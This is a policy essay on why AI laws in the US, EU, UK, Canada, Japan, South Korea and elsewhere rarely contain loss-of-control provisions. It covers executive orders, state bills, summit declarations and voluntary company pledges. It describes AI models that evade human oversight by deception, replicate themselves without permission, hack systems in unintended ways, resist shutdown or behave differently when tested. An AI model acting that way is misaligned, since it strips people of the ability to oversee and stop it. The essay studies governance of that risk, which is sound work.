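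Lawmakers and regulators have sometimes departed from the forms they inherited. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by use, and negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority kept its old reporting channel but told firms to use it when suspicion arises from generative AI or deepfakes. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, included a condition on retaining control of AI systems in its 2023 Data Protection Regulations. That condition applies to commercial deployment and would not cover a developer's laboratory, but it shows that data protection rules can address loss of control.

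Other countries that borrowed from the EU's AI rules mostly borrowed the earlier part. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside South Korea, others have taken up the classification of high-risk uses, and that no country has adopted the EU's class of general-purpose models by name. This is what we would expect if drafters defaulted to familiar kinds of law, because a drafter who already knows data protection and consumer law will find rules for recruitment software easier to adapt than rules for models. Timing could explain the pattern equally well, since the high-risk system had been public for years before the general-purpose rules were final.

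The explanation risks becoming too flexible to test. If a law's silence on loss of control counts as inheritance and any provision on it counts as an override, no law could contradict the explanation. Pierson's definition of path dependence makes it somewhat easier to test, because it requires that changing course be hard and getting harder. That is doubtful for AI laws, which are only a few years old. *Accountability in AI* estimated in 2021 that AI had moved from principles to regulatory proposals about twice as fast as data protection had. Creating a regulator is expensive, but adding a clause that names loss of control is not, and California's takes up only a few lines. Path dependence can explain why the first draft had no such clause, but it is a much less convincing reason for leaving one out after an adviser or legislator has asked for it.

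If AI laws inherited their form from data protection law, we should find that nobody raised loss of control while the laws were being written. Early drafts should contain no provision on it, witnesses should talk about bias, privacy and transparency, and officials should give no reason for the omission because nobody asked for one. The Senate seminar of 2022 fits this explanation, although one event is weak evidence about a process that lasted years and heard many experts. A bill like California's SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty and which the governor vetoed, does not fit. Nor does a government whose own advisers described the risk to it before it legislated.

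## The case that competition and deregulation kept such provisions out

Inheritance can explain why laws omit loss of control where nobody raised the subject. A second explanation covers cases where somebody proposes a duty on frontier developers, but the government delays, weakens or blocks it to protect the country's competitiveness. The duty might slow domestic companies while a rival country's companies carry on, or persuade a developer to build its next data centre elsewhere.

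### Rivalry, investment and lobbying

People who offer this explanation usually run together three pressures that work differently.

Competition between states gives each a reason to oppose rules that slow it more than its rivals. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent assessments in mid-2026 put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. If the United States required three months of control tests before a model's release and China did not, the tests would use up the whole lead at the low end of that range, but only if the American developer did nothing else while it waited. A rule that bound both countries would remove this objection. The objection also seems weaker for loss of control than for other risks, because a state gains little by being first to build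 a system that it cannot direct.

According to Prabhakar and colleagues, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, so a British minister has some reason to worry about deterring investors. But a developer cannot escape rules such as the EU's by moving unless it also gives up its European customers, because the rules apply to any model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. Schwab and colleagues also recount an argument that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice change the model itself, which makes it costly to keep a laxer version for other markets. If that is right, a second country could copy those measures at little extra cost to developers. The countries with the least investment also do not always propose the lightest rules. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers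 in the same study, although neither has enacted them.

Companies lobby for their own interests, which may differ from those of the country they operate in. A large developer may welcome a duty that also binds its competitors, or accept a strict national rule in exchange for relief from fifty state ones.

A politician can feel all three pressures but mention only the most respectable one, normally competition with a rival state. A government's stated reasons are therefore better evidence of which arguments it thought would persuade people than of its motives.

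### The 2023 order and its revocation

For fifteen months the United States had a federal order that addressed loss of control. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Its main safety rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning very large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of how they might do so: helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful hacking, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

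This clause named loss of control and came with a duty. The order required the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, issued guidance on red-team testing, developers had to include the results of any tests related to self-replication. The reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 computing operations, which California later adopted.

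The order required developers to report the results of any tests they had run, but not to run any. It created no duty to shut a system down, no power to order a halt, and no duty to report an actual loss of control. It was also easy to undo, because a president can cancel an executive order in a day.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, in an order that cancelled a batch of Biden's policies, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he gave his reasons in Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to review everything agencies had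 done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would "stifle private sector innovation".

Trump's revocation of Biden's order fits this explanation better than any other episode in the federal record, because a government removed a provision that named loss of control and gave economic reasons in its own documents. But Biden's order also dealt with civil rights, procurement and much else, and Trump's objections included "ideological bias" in AI systems. Trump's Executive Order 14179 does not mention control or self-replication, and nothing in it suggests that anybody in the White House considered the clause separately from the rest of Biden's order.

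### Washington from February 2025 to June 2026

Vice President JD Vance took the same position abroad at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

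The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, contained more than 90 actions, one of which was to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. The plan also proposed to fund research on AI interpretability, control and robustness, but it did not propose to require anything of developers.

The bargaining was most visible in May 2026, when Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity that would have set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House had invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, with some executives already in the air. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

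The companies' role in this is harder to establish. Fortune (2026) attributed the decision to lobbying by technology executives, and The Washington Times (2026) named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and the AI adviser David Sacks as people who had reportedly spoken to Trump before he postponed the order. However, Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) described technology companies as broadly supportive of model testing. One concern it recorded, which was hardly an objection to testing itself, was that a company that had given the US government a model for 90 days might be unable to share it with allied governments for their own safety tests.

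Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It cut the request for access to models before release from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The order's first paragraph attributes America's lead partly to a refusal to burden innovation with regulation.

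The signed order's review period is two thirds shorter than the earlier version's, and the industry's stated objection to the longer period was commercial. But the order never had a loss-of-control provision, so commercial objections did not remove one. The review was voluntary in both versions, and the signed order selects models by their hacking ability, so a model that evaded its developers but was not good at cyberattacks would fall outside the review. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of making models follow human values, to protecting systems against outside attack.

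The administration did sometimes intervene. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable". The Congressional Research Service also briefly mentions that the administration had required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not identify the legal power involved. The administration was evidently willing to stop access to a model for security reasons, but it opposed general rules from which developers could have known in advance when it might do so.

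### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Because there was no federal frontier AI statute to repeal, the dispute moved to state laws. Federal pre-emption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws on the same subject, could remove the only binding provisions outside the EU that name loss of control. No federal pre-emption statute existed at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The table lists the main attempts, drawn from that article, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

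| Date | Measure | Intended effect on state AI laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | New Republican wording in Congress | No enforcement | Not enacted |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against states; loss of some broadband grants | In force |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | One "minimally burdensome" national standard | Proposal only |
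| June 2026 | House discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan | Three-year pre-emption | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Treats conflicting state laws as already displaced | Proposal only |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | No new state duties on developers in three areas | Pending; Trahan is rewriting it |

Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out the reasoning most fully. In it, Trump argued that the country is in a race with adversaries, that companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation", and that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous"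 state laws and made the states that had them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, but California's SB 53 would also be a plausible target. The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may violate the constitutional right to free speech by forcing developers to disclose information, and SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. The national law that the order directs officials to draft would spare state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and the states' own purchases of AI, but not frontier safety. The argument about start-ups fits SB 53 badly, however, because the law's heavier duties apply only to large developers.

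A president cannot annul a state law by decree, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has repeatedly argued that federal agencies cannot either. But pressure may lead states to change their laws without a court ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its law with a version that mostly requires notices, before any court had decided the suits that the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had brought against the original. Butler's group complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

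Utah's HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, came closer to the subject. It would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The quoted words include no reason, economic or otherwise. The bill later died in the Senate, and Fiefia intends to bring it back. He opposes federal pre-emption, but at a debate that Keith describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), he said the states should keep subjects such as deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic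 risks that cross state lines, which are the risks his own bill came nearest to covering.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further than Colorado's retreat. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas covered by the duties in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" might spare laws already in force. A state could perhaps still impose a shutdown duty, which falls into none of the three areas.

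Trahan's revision would make the pre-emption clause a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would survive. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. As of December 2026, pre-emption had not removed any loss-of-control provision from law.

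### Reasons given in London, Ottawa, Tokyo and Seoul

The British case is the most relevant because it involved a bill about frontier models. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation on developers of the most powerful AI. The bill would have required companies to give large models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill while they sought to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared stronger regulation would make the country less attractive to AI companies. The evidence for this economic motive comes from those unnamed sources, and in public ministers kept saying they meant to legislate.

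Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed because a political crisis ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, not because of an argument about costs. The reasons for not reviving it came that June, when Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on AI's economic benefits. He also pointed out that neither the United States nor China wanted constraining rules.

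In Japan, a government study group advised in early 2025 that the government should use the law only where companies' own efforts could not deal with a risk. Ministers said they wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The resulting statute relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity.

South Korea passed binding duties in December 2024 while aiming to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its science ministry then promised companies at least a year without fines so they could adapt. Economic concerns postponed enforcement but did not stop the legislature from regulating general-purpose models.

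All four governments gave economic growth as a reason for regulating lightly, which gives this explanation some support. But growth is a reason for having fewer rules of every kind, so it doesn't explain why a country willing to write rules on transparency or discrimination left out loss of control.

### What companies spent

*MIT Technology Review* reported that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Much larger sums went into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over state ones and began with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports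 AI safeguards. American lobbying disclosures list a company's total spending and the topics it lobbied on, but not the amount spent on each topic, so nobody can tell from them how much went to opposing a duty on loss of control.

Trade associations argue on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated in November 2025 that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, an assumption that nobody independent has checked. The association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, says that a consistent national standard matters more to the industry than pre-emption for its own sake, and that conflicting rules are hardest on small firms.

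The association does not always win. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The 99 to 1 vote in the Republican-majority Senate also went against the industry.

### Laws and drafts from before the turn

The deregulatory turn is usually dated to Trump's election in November 2024. If it caused the absence of loss-of-control provisions, texts from before that date should contain them more often. Most don't:

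- Illinois's law on AI in video job interviews, in force since 2020, and New York City's 2021 rule on bias audits for hiring software.
- The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, of April 2021, which did not yet cover general-purpose models.
- Canada's draft Act of June 2022. It would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, which is a halt power of sorts, but loss of control appeared nowhere in it.
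- China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, from 2022 and 2023.
- Brazil's PL 2338, of 2023.
- Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, of May 2024.

Three texts from the same years did address loss of control: Biden's order, the final AI Act with its recital, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed before the election. AI laws therefore already usually lacked such provisions when policy turned toward competition and deregulation.

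But governments feared losing business before November 2024. In its 2023 white paper on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, the British government declined to legislate because rigid new requirements could hold innovation back. So the dates show only that Washington's change of policy did not create the gap. Economic caution may well have helped create it earlier, even if no politician said so.

### Legislating during the turn

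The American states are the hardest cases to reconcile with this explanation. California's Governor Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote on the moratorium. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month Trump threatened to sue states over such laws. Illinois followed in July 2026, five days after the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on its own theory of pre-emption. California is home to several of the leading frontier developers and would lose the most if they left, so on a simple version of the investment argument it should have been the last state to act.

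All three laws, however, mainly require developers to publish and report information, which is a small burden compared with having to pass a control test before release. SB 1047, which would have required more, failed. Competition may have limited how much these legislatures required without stopping them from passing requirements.

The EU's actions also don't fit a simple version of this explanation. Under pressure to ease its AI rules, it postponed the duties on high-risk systems but not those on general-purpose models. A government mainly concerned with competing to build the most capable models might have done the reverse. But the EU's choice is compatible with concern for its own companies, because the postponed duties would have fallen on many European firms that sell or use software for purposes such as hiring and credit, while the duties on the most capable models fall on a handful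 of mostly American developers. That choice may not last. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

Someone who thinks competition matters most can concede that the gap existed before governments turned to competition and deregulation, and reply that the turn explains why they did not fill it. By 2025 the risk was better known, and governments could have copied a provision from Biden's order or the European Code. This reply is persuasive for the US federal government, which had a clause naming loss of control and removed it, and fairly persuasive for the United Kingdom, which had promised a frontier bill. It is less persuasive for Canada and Japan, where nobody had proposed such a provision. Canada's lapsed draft did not mention loss of control, and the Japanese government's stated reasons give no sign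 that it considered addressing it.

If competition kept these provisions out, the legislative record should show that drafts included them and that someone deleted, weakened or blocked them, citing cost, investment or a rival's progress. The revocation of Biden's order fits this description, although the relevant clause was a small part of what was revoked. The Utah bill was blocked, but without a published economic reason. The order of June 2026 lost 60 days of review, but that review had nothing to do with control. A provision dropped because officials thought the danger speculative, or because companies had promised to deal with it themselves, would support a different explanation.

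## The case that governments preferred voluntary commitments and summits

Companies had promised to deal with such risks themselves, often because governments asked them to. From 2023, ministers met at international AI summits, signed joint declarations and collected written pledges from developers. One of these texts describes loss of control more fully than California's statute. This suggests a third explanation, that governments recognised the risk but dealt with it through soft law, and then saw less need to legislate.

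### What a pledge offers a government

Governments can usually secure voluntary pledges faster than they can pass laws. The EU took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. The White House secured commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, two months after President Biden called in the heads of four of them. It did so without a vote in Congress, which it might well have lost.

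A pledge can also reach firms that a national parliament cannot easily regulate. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies made these commitments in May 2024, including Zhipu of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea. A British law could bind these firms only to the extent that they did business in Britain.

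Voluntary pledges are also easy to revise. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are expected to let their approaches "evolve" with the science and need only explain the changes publicly. That flexibility is sensible while nobody agrees on how to measure loss of control, but it also lets a company weaken its promises.

### The wording on control from 2023 to 2026

| Text | Date | Who made it | Treatment of loss of control |
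|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies, with 8 more in September | Tests for self-replication |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Named briefly |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Not named; promise to stop if risks are too high |
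| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Described in detail |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 89 countries and organisations | None |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | President Trump and 6 companies | Unintended hacking by models |

One item in the 2023 commitments touches on loss of control. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what companies should look for when they test their own models by attacking them, including whether models can "make copies of themselves". The companies promised to look for this ability but did not commit to any particular response if they found it. The shorter fact sheet, recorded in AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), leaves the item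 out and mentions biosecurity, cybersecurity and wider effects on society.

Four months later the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK, the United States and China all joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which attributes substantial risks from frontier AI to misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, whose final text negotiators settled after the summit. The phrase very probably came from the declaration, but recitals impose no duties.

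The fullest description came from the second summit, in Seoul. Australia's Department of Industry, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reproduces both the leaders' declaration, which does not mention control, and the statement that ministers signed the next day. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were getting round safeguards, deceiving people, and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". This description covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities and does not require death or injury, so the escaped chip-design agent from the earlier example would clearly fall within it. Britain, the United States, Japan, India, Canada and South Korea all signed the statement, but China did not.

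Despite this description, the ministers promised only to work with companies to identify thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This promise, which news reports called a "kill switch", concerns a company's decisions, and a company could keep it without any reliable means of stopping a model that resisted. The companies' text never mentions loss of control. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise in full with a framework that covered only biological weapons and hacking. The Seoul texts therefore put the clear account of the risk and the strong promise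 to stop in separate documents, by different parties.

The Paris summit did not set the thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked*, a news report on a draft of the summit's statement, reported that the draft omitted them and had no plan to develop them later. The draft commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised continued work on risks to "information integrity". The summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The final text also does not address control. It covers only civil uses of AI, as did the earlier summits' texts, according to the copy in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

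The New Delhi summit of February 2026 went further in the same direction. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) sets out aims on subjects such as access to computing, skills, science and energy efficiency. Its paragraph on secure AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and does not mention control. Companies also pledged there to gather evidence of how people use AI and to evaluate models in more languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summits as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI to its real-world impact. More governments endorsed the Delhi declaration than any earlier summit text, perhaps because it required so little of them. Its endorsers included the United States and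 Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris.

The subject partly returned in September 2026, when Trump met technology executives at the White House after some of them urged a slower pace of development. The meeting led to a one-page accord, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives the auditor's reports. The controls should monitor models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

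That last clause covers one form of loss of control, and because it applies during training, it reaches further than a rule about products on sale. But the accord does not mention models that evade or resist the people running them, and its signatories do not promise to keep the ability to shut a model down or to tell the government when something goes wrong. It also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

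### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the commitment most relevant to a model copying itself to another server. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. But the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security that published nothing would get zero, so the study is better evidence of how open companies are than of what they do.

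The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required companies to produce a document. By the end of 2025, twenty companies had signed the commitments, and METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Several of the policies go beyond the pledge. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the evaluation company Apollo Research, note that Google DeepMind committed to assessing whether its models have abilities that could help them "undermine human control", and that OpenAI has discussed loss of control in the reports it publishes with its models. Loss of control therefore entered some companies' policies without any government asking for it by name.

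In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. The dispute remained unresolved because the commitments set no deadline for such a report and name nobody to settle disagreements.

Canada's voluntary code had a different weakness. The government published it in September 2023 for developers of generative AI, describing it as a set of measures to adopt before binding rules under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The first signatories included the developer Cohere, BlackBerry, OpenText and the telephone company Telus, but none of the large American laboratories. The code's principle on human oversight is about monitoring systems after release. The code remained in place after the bill failed, but the developers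 whose models posed the greatest risk had not signed it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a promise. From 2023, the policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, though it added regular public risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge was the closest thing in the industry to a promise to halt, and Anthropic dropped it under competitive pressure that a law binding every developer would have relieved. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing, and may not delay a dangerous model by much if a rival builds it.

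Nobody had the legal power to prevent the change, and SB 53 would not have provided it. The California law lets a developer alter its framework if it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. Federal consumer law might offer some leverage. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce public pledges. That might work against a company that breaks its pledge, but not against one that openly changes the pledge first, as Anthropic did. It also depends on the pledge being public. In September 2026 a group of organisations had to ask Trump to release the voluntary framework under which federal agencies review frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders could not tell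 whether those reviews covered loss of control.

### Displacing law or preparing it

On one reading, the commitments took the place of law. A minister who has announced that sixteen companies will stop if the risk becomes too high can point to that promise when asked for a bill, and legislators have less reason to spend time on one. This reading fits the survey by Schwab and colleagues, which found that sixteen of its twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects studied, but that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Even definitions of general-purpose AI appeared mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where a precise definition matters least.

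The other reading is that the pledges were a first step. *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), in the copy kept by Digital Watch, calls them that, and the Biden administration announced them together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Within three months Biden's order had added a duty to report the results of the self-replication tests that the companies had promised to run, but the legislation never came.

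California went beyond voluntary commitments with SB 53, which made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. According to the law's opening findings, major developers already published such frameworks as normal practice, but not all of them reported consistently enough. Similarly, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a promised bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but the bill stalled. The signatories of the September 2026 accord also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

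The Californian case supports the first-step reading, but it also shows that pledges tend to become weaker when they are written into law. The state adopted the parts that involve writing and publishing, but not the promise to refrain from developing a model whose risks are too high, which was the part of the Seoul text that would have burdened developers most. It also did not add a shutdown duty, which no company had offered in any of the texts in the table. Lawmakers who start from what companies already do are unlikely to require something that companies have never agreed to do. Voluntary commitments may thus have affected the content of the laws more than whether any were passed.

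It is doubtful that governments' preference for voluntary commitments was a separate reason their laws left out loss of control. When Trump settled on a voluntary review of frontier models in June 2026, his stated worry was America's lead over China, so competition explains that choice. In Paris, the wording on control disappeared under a summit chief who thought there was no evidence for the danger, so doubt about the risk explains that omission. Pledges would be a separate cause only if a government had been ready to legislate and held back because companies had promised to act. The Biden administration, Britain and Canada all planned laws while relying on commitments, but a divided Congress, fear of losing investment and a lapsed parliamentary session explain their failure to pass them at least as well. None of the three governments gave the pledges as its reason for stopping.

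Attending summits did not prevent legislation either. The EU joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts and later enacted its AI Act. California, New York and Illinois had no seat at the summits, so they could not address their concern by signing a declaration. Three states with nearly identical statutes are too few to show whether this made them readier to legislate.

This explanation leads to a more specific expectation than the others so far. Countries that took part in the summits should name loss of control in their soft law but not in their binding law, and countries that did not take part should mention it in neither. South Korea is the best example. In May 2024 it co-chaired the summit whose ministers described models that deceive people and replicate without permission, and in December its parliament passed a binding AI Act that names no catastrophic risk. Britain, India and China, which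 were all at Bletchley, also mention the risk only in guidance or recommendations. But nearly every country lacks a binding provision on loss of control, so that absence would fit any explanation. The useful comparison is between the guidance of countries that took part and the guidance of countries that did not.

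## The case that governments lacked the expertise to write the rules

In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak argued against rushing to regulate AI and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government said that every country would eventually have to legislate, but only once understanding of the risks had matured. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting the public release of model weights for the time being. It thought the evidence was insufficient to settle the question and wanted the government to improve its ability to collect and assess evidence first.

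These statements suggest that laws lack loss-of-control provisions because governments did not know enough to write them. Officials may lack technical staff and access to the models, which a government can fix by hiring people and demanding access. It may also be that nobody, inside or outside government, can yet state a testable threshold for loss of control, in which case hiring will not help until the research improves.

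### Staff and access

The company that built a frontier model holds most of the information a regulator would need about it. Specialist testers outside government also struggle to get this information. Schwab and colleagues cite reports from independent evaluators that developers give them inconsistent access and allow days rather than weeks for testing. They also cite an analyst's view that the EU's AI Office has too few resources for its mandate, so developers may end up leading the implementation of the Code of Practice.

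Access can also stop without warning. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, published in The Indian Express, cites reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said testing of the latest models was under way. But he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

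Governments have responded to the shortage of expertise mainly by building safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Schwab and colleagues found an evaluation body in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the EU. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The other ten can publish or advise but cannot make a developer change a model. Of the study's 136 provisions on evaluation, 23 set up institutes, testing schemes or standards programmes without requiring anyone to undergo a test. The researchers describe this sequence as "capacity first, obligation deferred".

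They conclude that the gap outside the EU is one of authority rather than capability. That goes somewhat further than their data, which cover the powers each body has on paper but not its staff, budget or technical skill. Some of the ten may therefore lack expertise as well, and Canada's institute was still expanding in 2026. The finding does show that a shortage of technical staff cannot be the only problem, because a government could hire excellent testers and still have no rule if it gave them no powers.

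### What a drafter would have to specify

The claim that nobody can yet state a threshold is harder to answer. A legislature that wanted to forbid the release of any model its developer cannot reliably stop would have to decide what to measure, what level counts as a pass, who does the measuring and what happens after a failure.

One possible measure is the share of trials in which a model keeps working after being told to stop. Another is the time engineers need to shut down every running copy. A developer could do well on one and badly on the other, because the first tests the model's behaviour and the second tests the company's systems.

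Setting a tolerated failure rate is harder still. Suppose the law tolerates one failure in 10,000 instructions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1/10,000, that chance falls below 5 percent after about 30,000 trials, so a tester needs about that many without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower. No number of trials could prove a failure rate of zero. The result also holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when tested.

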